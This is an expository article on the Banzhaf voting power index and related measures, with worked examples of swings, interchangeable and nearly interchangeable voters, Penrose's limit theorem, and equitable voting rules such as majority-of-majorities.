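# Banzhaf power of symmetric and nearly symmetric voters, within one voting body and between bodies

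## Voting rules, swings and the four Banzhaf figures

The Banzhaf index measures how much influence a voting rule gives to each person, party or state that votes under it. For each voter, it counts how many of the possible yes-no splits among the other voters leave the decision to that voter. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have applied the index to the US Electoral College, the Council of the European Union and the county boards of New York State, where members may cast different numbers of votes.

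Counting is necessary because a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes a council that decides by simple majority and whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. No member can pass anything alone, but any two can together, so all three have the same influence. Larger bodies often contain voters who are alike in this way despite unequal votes, and others who are nearly alike or alike only in some weaker sense. Calculating the index for such voters requires careful definitions, partly because four different quantities are called Banzhaf power.

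### Rules and coalitions

A simple voting game is a yes-or-no voting rule, defined by the list of groups that can pass a proposal. Voting theorists call any set of voters a coalition, and a winning coalition is one whose yes votes are enough to pass the proposal. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) avoid the word "coalition" in *A Priori Voting Power* because it suggests a pact. In this theory, a coalition is only the set of people who happen to vote yes, even if they have never spoken to one another.

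Three conditions exclude perverse rules. A unanimous yes passes the proposal, a unanimous no defeats it, and switching a vote from no to yes never makes a proposal fail. The basic theory leaves out abstention, so every voter votes yes or no. A coalition is the set of voters who vote yes, so n voters can form 2^n coalitions, which is eight for three voters and sixteen for four.

Most familiar examples are weighted rules. Each voter has a weight, and a proposal passes when the weights of the yes voters add up to at least a quota q. The usual notation is [q; w1, w2, ...]. Very different numbers can describe the same rule. Napel's council is [50.1; 48, 37, 15], but it can also be written [2; 1, 1, 1], because both have the same winning coalitions. Some rules stated without weights can also be written as weighted rules. The UN Security Council needs nine yes votes out of fifteen and no veto from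 its five permanent members. If one ignores abstentions, that is the rule [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, ..., 1], with ten members of weight 1.

Other rules cannot be expressed as weights and a quota. One of Napel's examples amounts to three pairs of voters, AB, CD and EF, where a proposal passes if both members of at least one pair support it. The coalitions AB and CDEF both win and together include each voter exactly once, so if weights existed, all six would sum to at least twice the quota. But ACE and BDF both lose and also include each voter exactly once, so the same six weights would sum to less than twice the quota, which is a contradiction. Napel also lists real cases, including the US federal legislative system and the procedure for amending the Canadian constitution. The Banzhaf count still works for these rules because it needs only the list of winning coalitions.

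### Swings, with a worked example

A swing for a given voter is a set of other voters that loses without that voter and wins with that voter. The voter is also called "critical" or "decisive" in such a case. A voter with no swings is powerless (a "dummy" or "null player" in other texts), even if it holds votes. Under [8; 5, 5, 1], the voter with one vote is powerless because the two large voters pass a proposal without it, and a single large voter fails even with its help.

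The rule [6; 4, 3, 2, 1] is small enough to work through completely. Call the voters A, B, C and D in order of weight. Of the sixteen coalitions, seven win:

| Winning coalition | Total weight | Voters whose exit would make it lose |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 7 | A, B |
| AC | 6 | A, C |
| ABC | 9 | A |
| ABD | 8 | A, B |
| ACD | 7 | A, C |
| BCD | 6 | B, C, D |
| ABCD | 10 | none |

Macmillan's *The Banzhaf Model*, a textbook chapter, gives a quick way to fill in the last column. A coalition's surplus is its weight minus the quota, and a member is critical when the member's own weight is larger than this surplus. ABC has a surplus of three votes, so only A, with four, is critical. The full coalition ABCD has a surplus of four, equal to A's weight, so even A can leave without changing the result.

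Each entry in the last column corresponds to one swing, the set that remains when the critical voter is removed. A has five swings, B and C have three each, and D has one, for a total of twelve. D's only swing is the set BC, which has five votes, one short of the quota.

A voter's swings always equal the number of winning coalitions that include the voter minus the number that do not, which gives a way to check such a table. A belongs to six of the seven winning coalitions and is missing from one, so it has five swings. D belongs to four and is missing from three, so it has one. The counts under any one rule are therefore either all odd or all even, so a hand calculation that gives 5, 3, 2 and 1 must contain a mistake.

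B and C have three swings each, although B holds three votes and C holds two. A has five swings, and the gap between A and B is much wider than their weights suggest. The rule [14; 10, 8, 5, 2] in the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Weighted voting* (2020) has the same seven winning coalitions, so the swing counts are again 5, 3, 3 and 1, and the largest voter has only two more votes than the next.

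### Four figures under one name

Total Banzhaf power is the raw number of swings of one voter. For A it is 5.

The absolute Banzhaf index is that number divided by 2^(n-1), the number of sets that the other n-1 voters can form. With four voters the divisor is eight, so A has 5/8, B and C have 3/8 each, and D has 1/8. The index is the probability that a voter can settle the outcome if every other voter chooses yes or no by tossing a fair coin, which makes all eight sets of yes voters equally likely. D can settle the outcome only if B and C both toss yes and A tosses no, which has a probability of 1/8. Critics have objected that real voters do not toss coins, but the assumption is a way of leaving out everything except the voting rule.

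A voter's normalized Banzhaf index is the voter's number of swings divided by the total for all voters. In the example the total is twelve, so the shares are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12, or about 42%, 25%, 25% and 8%. Because the shares add up to 1, they are convenient for comparing members of the same body, but only the absolute index is safe for comparing voters in different bodies.

Sensitivity is the sum of all the voters' absolute indices. Under the coin-toss assumption, it is the average number of voters who could reverse the result by changing their own vote. For [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], it is 12/8, or 1.5.

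| Voter | Weight | Total Banzhaf power | Absolute index | Normalized index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 5/8 | 5/12 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3/8 | 3/12 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3/8 | 3/12 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| All voters | 10 | 12 swings | 1.5 (sensitivity) | 1 |

If A joins a random set of the other three voters, the chance of changing the outcome is 5/8, or 62.5%. A's normalized index is 5/12, or about 42%, so it is not this probability. Textbooks often present the normalized index as a probability, and the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy wrongly describes it as the chance that a voter changes the outcome by joining a coalition. Napel warns that normalizing destroys any meaningful probabilistic interpretation. The 5/12 is only the chance that a swing drawn at random from the list of twelve belongs to A, which does not measure how often A changes the outcome.

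"Total Banzhaf power" has two meanings in the literature. Rushdi and Rushdi (2023), in *Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices*, use it for one voter's count, as do Alan Taylor and Allison Pacelli in their textbook *Mathematics and Politics*. The textbook chapter *Calculating Corruption* calls that count the voter's "Banzhaf power" and uses "total Banzhaf power" for the sum over all voters. In the example, the phrase therefore means 5 for A in the first usage and 12 for the whole body in the second. From here on, it has the one-voter meaning.

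The term "Banzhaf power index" is also ambiguous. Macmillan's chapter uses it for the raw count, so A's index is 5, while the Institute uses it for 5/12. The chapter adds that Banzhaf's original definition also counted the cases in which a voter's no was critical. Every critical yes has a matching critical no, so the original figure is double the raw count, or 10 for A. The ratios between voters are the same in all these versions.

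### Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman

Three people arrived at the same measure from different starting points, two of them without knowing that anyone had reached it before. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, describe this history as repeated reinvention.

Lionel Penrose, a British researcher in genetics and psychiatry, proposed the first of these measures in 1946. The United Nations was new, and Penrose wanted to know how a world assembly should share out its votes. Penrose started from r, the chance that a voter ends up on the winning side. Even a powerless voter is on the winning side half the time by luck, so Penrose measured power as r - 1/2. In a short book of 1952, Penrose doubled this to 2r - 1.

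If r is a voter's chance of being on the prevailing side, then 2r - 1 equals the absolute Banzhaf index, p, which is the voter's chance of being decisive. A decisive voter always prevails. A voter who is not decisive prevails half the time, because the others have already fixed the result and the voter's coin toss has an even chance of matching it. So r = p + (1 - p)/2, which gives 2r - 1 = p. Under [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], A is on the prevailing side in 13 of the 16 possible divisions, so A's index is 2 × 13/16 - 1 = 5/8. Voting theorists largely forgot Penrose's work for decades, but many now call the absolute index the Penrose measure.

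John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, took up the question in 1965. The US Supreme Court had recently ruled that each person's vote should be worth the same, and some legislatures hoped to comply by giving their members votes of unequal weight. Banzhaf counted the combinations of votes in which a member could change the outcome, mainly to compare one member with another. At first he deliberately assumed nothing about how likely each combination was. Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption there is no reason to count all combinations equally.

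The gap had closed by *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf 1968), an analysis of the Electoral College. The article treats all combinations as equally likely and defines a voter's power as the fraction of them in which that voter can alter the result. For A the fraction is 10/16, which is again 5/8. Banzhaf also distinguishes the power the rules give a voter from the voter's real chance of affecting a particular election, which depends on things like the strength of the parties in each region. Banzhaf's followers introduced the normalized index, the version most people now see under Banzhaf's name, but Felsenthal and Machover do not know who used it first.

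The sociologist James Coleman was interested in what a body as a whole can do. His *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) counts every possible set of yes voters once, regardless of the order in which they vote, and splits a member's power into the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. The better-known version appeared in 1971.

In the example, if a proposal has passed, one of the seven winning coalitions has formed. A could have stopped it in five of those cases, so A's power to prevent is 5/7. If a proposal has failed, one of the nine losing coalitions has formed. A could have got it passed in five of those cases, so A's power to initiate is 5/9. Weighting these two figures by the chances of passing and failing, 7/16 and 9/16, and adding them gives 5/8. Coleman never combined the two figures this way, which Felsenthal and Machover find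 puzzling.

### The Shapley-Shubik index

The main rival to the Banzhaf index, the Shapley-Shubik index, predates Banzhaf's work. Shapley and Shubik (1954) derived it from game theory in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. Voters join a coalition one at a time, in random order, and the voter who turns it into a winning coalition is pivotal. A voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the probability of being pivotal when all orders are equally likely. Every order has exactly one pivotal voter, so the indices always add up to 1. According to Felsenthal and Machover, the index was originally interpreted as an estimate of a voter's share in a fixed prize that the winners divide, whereas Penrose and Banzhaf were measuring influence over whether a proposal passes.

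Under [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], A is pivotal in ten of the 24 orders, B and C in six each and D in two. The Shapley-Shubik shares are therefore 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12, identical to the normalized Banzhaf index. The two indices agree here because every swing is a set of one or two voters, and among four voters each such set accounts for the same number of orders. In general, swings of different sizes count differently in the Shapley-Shubik index, and Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, call the two indices comparable but not equivalent. They differ under Napel's five-voter rule [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. The largest voter has 45% on the Shapley-Shubik index and 44% on the normalized Banzhaf index, the second voter has 20% on both, and each of the three smallest has about 11.7% on the first and 12% on the second.

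## Interchangeable and nearly interchangeable voters

Under the rule [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], B and C have equal swing counts because replacing one with the other never changes whether a coalition wins. AB and AC both win, ABD and ACD both win, BD and CD both lose, and B and C each lose alone.

Two voters i and j are interchangeable if swapping one for the other never changes whether a coalition wins. The swap changes only coalitions that contain exactly one of them. So if v is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one, i and j are interchangeable when v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every set S of the other n-2 voters.

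If voter X is interchangeable with Y, and Y with Z, then X is also interchangeable with Z. Swapping X and Z is the same as swapping X with Y, then Y with Z, then X with Y again, and none of these swaps changes a result. The voters under any rule therefore fall into separate classes called types. The rule [6; 4, 3, 2, 1] has three types: A alone, B with C, and D alone. The UN Security Council, leaving abstentions aside, has two, the permanent members and the rest. Any powerless voters form a type of their own. Whether a coalition wins depends only on how many members it has from each type, which makes swings quicker to count.

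### Ranking voters who are not interchangeable

In 1956, John Isbell proposed a way to compare voters of different types. Voter i is at least as desirable as voter j if every coalition S that contains neither voter and wins when j joins also wins when i joins instead. The two are interchangeable if the reverse also holds; otherwise, i is strictly more desirable. Under [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], A is strictly more desirable than B and C, who are strictly more desirable than D.

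Some voters cannot be ranked in this way. Under the rule with the three winning pairs AB, CD and EF, B wins with A but not with C, while D wins with C but not with A. Neither A nor C is at least as desirable as the other, so they are incomparable. A complete game is a simple voting game with no incomparable voters. Under Alan Taylor and Allison Pacelli's test for completeness, restated by Kaniovski and Kurz (2018) in *Representation-Compatible Power Indices*, whenever any two winning coalitions trade one member for another, at least one of them must still win. The three-pair rule fails the test because if AB and CD trade A for C, they become BC and AD, which both lose.

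Every weighted rule is complete, since replacing a member with a heavier voter cannot lower a coalition's total. Freixas and Kurz (2018), in *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power*, note that the converse holds for games with up to five voters, and they give an exception with six. In their example, two voters are yellow and four are blue, and a proposal needs at least three yes votes, at least one of them yellow. A yellow voter is always at least as useful as a blue one, so the game is complete. But one yellow and two blue voters win, and so do the other yellow and the other two blue. If the same six voters are regrouped into the two yellow and the four blue, both groups lose. No set of weights can produce these results, by the same argument as for the three-pair rule.

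The procedure for amending the Canadian constitution is a real rule of this kind. An amendment needs the support of at least seven of the ten provinces, together holding at least half of the population. Freixas and Kurz use census figures from 1960, which gave Ontario 34% of the population, Quebec 29%, and the other eight provinces between 1% and 9% each. Those eight have 37% in total, so a successful group must include Ontario or Quebec. Either one reaches half with any six of the eight. Ontario and Quebec therefore form one type and the other eight provinces another, so Prince Edward Island, with 1% of the population, is interchangeable with British Columbia, with 9%.

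### The difference between two swing counts

A short calculation connects these definitions to the Banzhaf index. Let i and j be two voters and S a set of the others. When the members of S vote yes and the remaining voters vote no, i can have a swing in two cases, one where j votes no and one where j votes yes. The first case adds v(S with i) - v(S) to i's swing count, which is 1 if i turns a losing S into a winning coalition and 0 otherwise. The second adds v(S with both) - v(S with j). The corresponding terms for j are v(S with j) - v(S) and v(S with both) - v(S with i).

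Subtract j's terms from i's, and both v(S) and v(S with both) cancel. What remains is v(S with i) - v(S with j), counted twice. Adding up over every S gives the identity:

swings of i - swings of j = 2 × the sum over all S of [v(S with i) - v(S with j)]

Each term in the sum is 1, 0 or -1. If a sets win with i but not with j, and b sets win with j but not with i, the difference between the two swing counts is 2(a - b). For A and B under [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], S can be any subset of {C, D}. Only S = {C} wins with one of them but not the other, because AC has the six votes needed and BC has five. So a is 1 and b is 0, and the difference is 2, which matches their swing counts of 5 and 3.

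If i and j are interchangeable, a and b are both zero, so the two voters have the same number of swings and equal power on both Banzhaf indices.

The converse holds in complete games. One of the two voters is always at least as desirable as the other, so a and b cannot both be positive. Equal swing counts then force both to be zero, which makes the voters interchangeable. The Banzhaf index always gives a strictly more desirable voter strictly more power, a property Kaniovski and Kurz call strong monotonicity. One can therefore read the types of voters in a weighted rule directly from its swing counts. In a game that is not complete, a and b can both be positive and equal, so voters who are not interchangeable may still have equal power.

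The identity also measures how far two voters are from being interchangeable. Dividing the swing difference by 2^(n-1) gives the gap between their absolute indices, (a - b)/2^(n-2). There are 2^(n-2) possible sets S, and for a + b of them it matters whether i or j joins. Under any rule, the size of the gap is at most the fraction of sets for which this matters, (a + b)/2^(n-2), and in a complete game the two are equal.

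This fraction is a natural measure of near-symmetry. If the other voters toss coins and exactly one of i and j votes yes, it is the chance that the outcome depends on which one. By this measure, Ontario and Prince Edward Island are surprisingly close. Which of them votes yes matters only when Quebec is against the amendment and at least six of the other seven provinces are for it. That happens in 8 of the 256 possible combinations of the other provinces' votes, or about 3%. Ontario has 93 swings and Prince Edward Island has 77, so their absolute indices are 18.2% and 15.0%. Ontario has 34 times the population but only about a fifth more power. Whether a gap of three percentage points is small depends on the size of the indices, and it would be large between voters with indices of 4% and 1%.

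Outside complete games, the fraction of sets for which the choice between two voters matters can be much larger than the gap in their power. Napel gives a rule with eight voters in two committees, both of which must approve a proposal. The first committee needs two of its four members, and the second uses the weighted rule [3; 2, 1, 1, 1]. A member of the first committee has 24 swings, and a one-vote member of the second has 22. Their absolute indices differ by only 1/64, yet the choice between them matters for 17 of the 64 sets of other voters. Nine of these sets win only with the first voter and eight only with the second, so their effects on the gap almost cancel. The Shapley-Shubik index reverses this ranking, giving the first voter 9.3% and the second 10.5%. According to Napel, the two indices can disagree on a ranking only when the voters are incomparable.

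The factor of 2 in the identity is another reason why swing counts under one rule are all odd or all even. Kurz (2014), in *Ready for the design of voting rules?*, adds a sharper test for decisive rules, in which exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins. With at least three voters, the difference between two swing counts under such a rule is a multiple of four. This is because the relevant sets S come in pairs. If S wins with i and loses with j, then the set of all voters outside S except i and j also wins with i and loses with j, so a and b are both even.

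### Why votes are a poor guide to symmetry

Suppose voter i has more votes than voter j under a weighted rule with quota q. A set S of other voters wins with i but loses with j exactly when its total weight is at least q - w_i and below q - w_j, a range of width w_i - w_j. The gap in swings between i and j is twice the number of sets S whose totals fall in this range, so it depends on which totals the other voters' weights can produce.

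In a small body, moving one vote can change the voters' power a lot. Under [51; 49, 49, 2], any two voters win, so all three are interchangeable and each has two swings. If one vote moves from the smallest voter to one of the large ones, the rule becomes [51; 50, 49, 1]. The two smaller voters can no longer win together, and the swings are now 3, 1 and 1. The voter with 49 votes has a third of the power of the voter with 50 and is interchangeable with the voter with 1.

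The table applies the window to these rules and to two real bodies from Moravian University's *Calculating Power*, a textbook section that lists the winning coalitions. In its examples, the Scottish Parliament has five parties with 47, 46, 17, 16 and 2 seats and a quota of 65, and the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, has the rule [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2].

| Body | Votes of the pair | Totals in the window | Sets S inside it | Swings of the pair |
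|---|---|---|---|---|
| [51; 49, 49, 2] | 49 and 2 | 2 to 48 | 0 of 2 | 2 and 2 |
| [51; 50, 49, 1] | 50 and 49 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 3 and 1 |
| [51; 50, 49, 1] | 49 and 1 | 2 to 49 | 0 of 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Scottish Parliament | 17 and 16 | 48 | 1 of 8 | 5 and 3 |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 and 2 | 49 to 62 | 0 of 8 | 3 and 3 |
| Nassau County | 28 and 21 | 30 to 36 | 8 of 16 | 16 and 0 |
| Nassau County | 21 and 2 | 37 to 55 | 0 of 16 | 0 and 0 |

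The Liberal Democrats had 16 seats in the Scottish Parliament and the Greens had 2, but the 14 extra seats gave the Liberal Democrats no additional power. The Conservatives had 17 seats, and their one extra seat over the Liberal Democrats did give them more power. Labour and the Greens together had 48 seats, so adding the Conservatives would give them the 65 needed for a majority, while adding the Liberal Democrats would give them only 64.

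Nassau County's board gave each district votes in proportion to its population. Hempstead had two representatives with 31 votes each, Oyster Bay had 28, North Hempstead 21, and Long Beach and Glen Cove 2 each. Any two of the three largest members had at least 59 votes, enough to pass a measure, while one of them with all three smaller members had at most 56, which was too few. Each large member therefore had a swing whenever exactly one of the other two voted yes, however the smaller members voted. This gave each large member 2 × 8 = 16 swings and the smaller members none, so the board had two types of voter. North Hempstead's 21 votes could never change the outcome, and it was interchangeable with Glen Cove. Banzhaf used this board to argue that weighted voting was unfair.

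*Approximating power by weights* (Kurz, 2018) describes a firm with three major owners holding 35%, 34% and 17%, and many small investors sharing the remaining 14%. Under simple majority rule, any two major owners can pass a proposal, but one cannot, even with the support of all the small investors. The three major owners are therefore interchangeable, and the small investors are powerless no matter how the 14% is divided among them.

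The types also depend on the quota. *The power of the largest player* (Kurz, 2018) describes a community association whose four property owners have shares of 50%, 26%, 15% and 9%. With a two-thirds quota, the two smallest owners are interchangeable, and the swings are 5, 3, 1 and 1. If the quota falls to 51%, the largest owner can win with any one ally, while the other three together have only 50% and lose. All three are then interchangeable, and the swings become 7, 1, 1 and 1.

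### A heavier voter never has less Banzhaf power

If i has at least as many votes as j, then i has at least as much Banzhaf power, a property called local monotonicity. Every set S that wins with j also wins with i, so b is zero and the identity gives a difference of 2a, which cannot be negative. It follows that if i has more Banzhaf power than j, then i must have more votes in every set of weights that describes the same rule.

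Some other power indices lack this property. The Public Good index, devised by Manfred Holler, counts only minimal winning coalitions, meaning those in which every member is critical. Under Napel's rule [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], with voters A to E, the minimal winning coalitions are AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE. B, with 20 votes, belongs to two of them, while C, with 15, belongs to three. If B replaces C in ACD, the new coalition, ABD, still wins, but B's extra votes make D unnecessary, so ABD is not minimal and is not counted. The Banzhaf index still counts ABD for B, and B has five swings to C's three.

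Felsenthal and Machover call such reversals pathological and would reject any power measure that produces them. Holler and Napel see them as useful because they can reveal features of a rule that other indices miss. In *The cost of getting local monotonicity*, Freixas and Kurz (2014) looked for a compromise by trying different weighted averages of the raw Public Good and Banzhaf counts. They found that the averages that are always locally monotonic lie closer to the Banzhaf index than to the Public Good index.

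### Bodies with many small voters

Local monotonicity determines which voter has more power, but not how much more. In large bodies, nearly equal weights often give nearly equal power. With many small voters, the totals that sets of voters can reach usually have no gaps, and the number of sets with each total follows a bell curve centred on half of all the votes. If the quota is also half, the window lies near the top of the curve, where it is almost flat, so the number of sets inside the window is roughly proportional to its width, which is the difference in votes. A voter's own swings are the sets of other voters whose totals lie between q - w and q, a window of width w, so by the same reasoning power is roughly proportional to votes.

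Penrose's 1952 book contains, without a rigorous proof, the idea now called Penrose's limit theorem. The claim is that, under certain conditions, if the number of voters grows without limit and the quota stays at half the total weight, the ratio between two voters' powers approaches the ratio between their weights. Lindner and Machover (2003) proved special cases. Their Banzhaf result assumes that all weights are whole numbers from a finite list and that all but finitely many voters have one of a group of recurring weights. As the body grows, the voters with each recurring weight must together keep at least some fixed positive share of the total weight, and no whole number larger than 1 may divide all the recurring weights. For voters with recurring weights, the power ratio then converges to the weight ratio.

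Real bodies with a few dozen voters can be close to this limit. Lindner (2008), in *A special case of Penrose's limit theorem when abstention is allowed*, treats the US Electoral College after the 2000 census as a weighted rule with 51 blocs and a quota of 270 out of 538. A state with 21 electors has a normalized Banzhaf index of 3.87%, and a state with 20 has 3.68%. The ratio of their indices is 1.051, almost the same as the ratio of their electors, 1.05. California departs most from proportionality, with 10.2% of the electors and 11.4% of the power. Lindner's rule of thumb is that power follows weight closely as long as the largest weight is not very many times the smallest.

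The theorem's conditions exclude several cases in which the result fails. In the simplest, one voter keeps 51% of the votes and has all the power, however many others share the remaining 49%. Napel describes a subtler case, in which one voter has a single vote, every other voter has two, and the quota is half the total. With four voters, the total is seven and any two voters with two votes each can win, so the voter with one vote is powerless. With five voters, the total is nine and any three voters can win, so the voter with one vote is interchangeable with the rest. As the body grows, this voter alternates between no power and an equal share, so the ratio of its power to another voter's never settles at one half.

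Even if every voter's share of the votes shrinks towards zero, power need not become proportional to votes. Kurz (2018), in *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*, constructs a family of rules with one larger voter and many single-vote voters. In one of these rules, the large voter has 242 votes, 2,662 others have one vote each, and the quota is 1,452. The large voter has 8.3% of the votes and about 99.9% of the normalized Banzhaf index. If the 2,662 small voters each toss a coin, the number of yes votes typically falls within about 26 of half, so the large voter's 242 votes almost always settle the result. In later members of the family, the large voter's share of the votes tends to zero while its share of the power tends to one.

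That example has only one large voter, so Lindner and Machover's theorem, which compares voters with recurring weights, does not apply to it. Kurz gives a second example in which the number of large voters also grows and they together keep about two thirds of the votes. The ratio of a large voter's weight to a small voter's grows without limit, and the ratio of their powers grows exponentially faster. Kurz conjectures that at a quota of one half, the total distance between vote shares and power shares is at most a constant times the largest share times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. Numerical tests on bodies with two sizes of voter and up to 1,000 members fit the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, power must follow weight closely in a large body whose members all have similar weights.

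A more basic problem is that the claim can fail when the quota is not one half. Chang, Chua and Machover (2006), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, tested the claim by simulation. Their results support it for the Banzhaf index only at a quota of 50%, and for the Shapley-Shubik index at every quota below 100%. Lindner and Owen (2007), in *Cases where the Penrose limit theorem does not hold*, proved one of the simulated counterexamples analytically.

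One of Kurz's examples shows what goes wrong. Half of the voters have two votes and half have one. Compare a two-vote voter i with a one-vote voter j, and let N(x) be the number of sets of the other voters with exactly x votes. Counting as before, j has N(q-1) + N(q-3) swings, and i has 2N(q-2) more. The ratio of their powers is therefore

1 + 2N(q-2) / [N(q-1) + N(q-3)]

When the quota is half, the three counts lie at the top of the bell curve and are almost equal, so the ratio is close to 2, as the weights suggest. At a higher quota they lie on the slope, where each count is a nearly constant multiple of its neighbour. The average of the outer two is then larger than the middle one, which pulls the ratio below 2. As the body grows, the ratio settles at about 1.92 for a two-thirds quota and 1.45 for a 90% quota. Under unanimity it is exactly 1, because each voter's only swing is the set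 of everyone else. Voters with different weights therefore become closer in power as the quota rises. As late as 2014, Kurz conjectured that the Banzhaf result would hold at every quota for voters of this kind.

A body can also combine many small voters with a few who stay large. Napel describes a shortcut for such cases, based on work by Shapley with Shapiro and with Dubey, including *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*. If thousands of small voters each toss a coin, about half of their votes will be yes, so one can leave them out, subtract half of their votes from the quota, and calculate the large voters' power among themselves.

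Suppose three shareholders own 20%, 15% and 10% of a company, 5,500 others own 0.01% each, and a proposal needs half of the shares to pass. The small shareholders contribute 27.5% on average, so the large ones need to contribute about 22.5%. Any two of them have enough, and none has enough alone. All three therefore have an absolute index of almost exactly 1/2, although one owns twice as much as another. They are not perfectly interchangeable, because the small shareholders could split very unevenly. But replacing the 20% owner's yes vote with the 10% owner's can change the outcome only if the small shareholders' yes votes total at least 2.5 percentage points more or less than their average, and the chance of that is far below one in a billion.

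The Shapley-Shubik index gives a very different result for the same company, with about 23%, 16% and 10% for the three large owners. In a random order of joining, anywhere from none to all of the small shareholders may join before a large owner, so they do not reliably contribute half of their votes. The large owners' different holdings then affect how often each is pivotal.

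## Voters with equal roles or equal power who are not interchangeable

Under every weighted rule, two voters with the same number of swings are interchangeable. If a rule has no weights, two voters can play the same role, or have the same Banzhaf index, even though swapping their votes sometimes changes the result.

Four conditions describe rules that treat all their voters equally. A rule is anonymous if all voters are interchangeable. It is equitable if, for any two voters, some relabelling symmetry carries one to the other. A relabelling symmetry is a rearrangement of the voters that leaves the set of winning coalitions unchanged. A rule is unbiased if all voters have the same chance of being decisive when each votes yes with the same probability p, whatever p is. It is Banzhaf-fair if these chances are equal at p = 1/2, even if they differ at other values of p.

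Every anonymous rule is equitable, every equitable rule is unbiased, and every unbiased rule is Banzhaf-fair. The converses do not hold in general, but the four conditions are equivalent in a complete game.

### Anonymous rules and May's theorem

If all voters are interchangeable, the rule is called anonymous. Only the number of yes votes then matters, so the rule always has the form "at least k yes votes", such as a two-thirds majority or unanimity.

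For rules that never tie, "neutral" means the same as "decisive". Exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins, so reversing every vote reverses the result. Under a rule that is both anonymous and neutral, the larger of two complementary coalitions must win. If the smaller one won, then by anonymity every coalition of its size would win, and so would every larger one, including its own complement, which neutrality rules out. The rule is therefore simple majority. With an even number of voters, a coalition of exactly half has a complement of the same size. Anonymity requires the same result for both and neutrality forbids it, so a rule can be both anonymous and neutral in that case only if it allows ties.

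May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive when ties and abstentions are allowed. Positively responsive means that any extra support for an option that is tied or ahead makes it win.

### Equal roles in a majority of majorities

In *Equitable Voting Rules*, Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2020) argue that treating voters equally does not require anonymity. In their main example, nine voters form three groups (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9). Each group decides by majority, and a majority of the groups decides the result.

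Suppose voters 1 to 5 vote yes and the others vote no. The first two groups approve the proposal, and it passes. If voters 5 and 9 exchange votes, the second and third groups have one yes vote each, and the proposal fails. Voters 5 and 9 are therefore not interchangeable. Voters 1, 2 and 4 can win with 5 but not with 9, while voters 1, 2 and 7 can win with 9 but not with 5. This means voters 5 and 9 are not comparable, so no set of weights can describe this rule.

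Swapping two voters in the same group never changes the result, and neither does swapping two whole groups. These swaps can be combined to put any voter in any other voter's position, so no voter has a special position and the rule is still equitable.

Bartholdi and colleagues distinguish equity from anonymity by separating people from roles. For example, if a hiring committee's chair decides alone and the other members vote only when the chair is indifferent, making someone else chair creates a different rule for the people on the committee. Who takes which role does not matter under an anonymous rule but can matter under an equitable one. Even so, nobody has a reason to prefer one role to another under an equitable rule, because whichever role a person takes, the others can arrange themselves so that every vote has the same result as before. Under the three-by-three rule, voters may care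 who shares their group, but not which group or seat is theirs.

Relabelling symmetries also explain why equitable rules give everyone equal power. If a relabelling symmetry carries voter i to voter j, it turns every swing of i into a swing of j with the same number of members, and the reverse relabelling turns it back. So i and j have the same number of swings of each size, and therefore the same Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices.

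Packel studied the same condition earlier, under the name equipotency, in *Transitive permutation groups and equipotent voting rules*. Packel found that May's theorem no longer singles out majority rule if equipotency replaces anonymity, and restored the result by adding two conditions. Bartholdi and colleagues note that France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States all use rules that resemble the nine-voter example. Such a rule is equitable only if the groups are equal in size, because a relabelling symmetry has to move whole groups onto one another.

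### How small a winning coalition can be

Under simple majority, a winning coalition always includes more than half of the voters. Under the three-by-three rule, four of the nine voters are enough if they form majorities in two groups. With many large groups, the minimum share falls towards a quarter, because a coalition needs just over half of the voters in just over half of the groups.

Further levels reduce the smallest share of voters that can win. If voters form groups of three, the groups form larger groups of three, and so on, each level triples the number of voters but only doubles the size of the smallest winning coalition. With n voters, that coalition has about n^0.63 members, and Bartholdi and colleagues prove that no equitable hierarchy of majorities can have a smaller one.

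Other equitable rules can do better in large bodies. Suppose n voters sit in a square grid, with departments as rows and university committees as columns. A row and a column together form a cross of 2√n - 1 voters. If all members of any cross agree, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority decides. Any two crosses share at least one voter, so they cannot vote unanimously for opposite choices.

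The grid needs a square number of voters, but a similar rule works for any number. Voters sit in a circle, and the longest unbroken run of people who vote the same way decides. If there is a tie for the longest run, the majority decides. With 100 voters, ten neighbours plus the voter in every tenth seat after them, 19 people in all, can impose any result, because the other voters cannot form a run longer than nine. In general, 2√n - 1 voters are enough, with √n rounded up.

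For 729 voters, the smallest winning coalitions are:

| Rule | Smallest winning coalition |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 365 |
| 27 groups of 27, two levels of majority | 196 |
| Groups of three, six levels of majority | 64 |
| A row and a column of a 27 × 27 grid | 53 |
| Lower limit for any neutral equitable rule | 27 |

Bartholdi and colleagues proved the lower limit, √n, with group theory. Bhatnagar's *Voting Rules That Are Unbiased But Not Transitive-Symmetric* (2019) proves it by counting alone. Let k be the size of the smallest winning coalitions and m their number. These coalitions have mk memberships in total, and since all voters have equal roles, each voter belongs to mk/n of them. Under a neutral rule, any two winning coalitions overlap, so each of the m coalitions must include at least one member of any given smallest coalition. That coalition's k members have k × mk/n = mk²/n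 memberships in total, so mk²/n must be at least m, and k must be at least √n.

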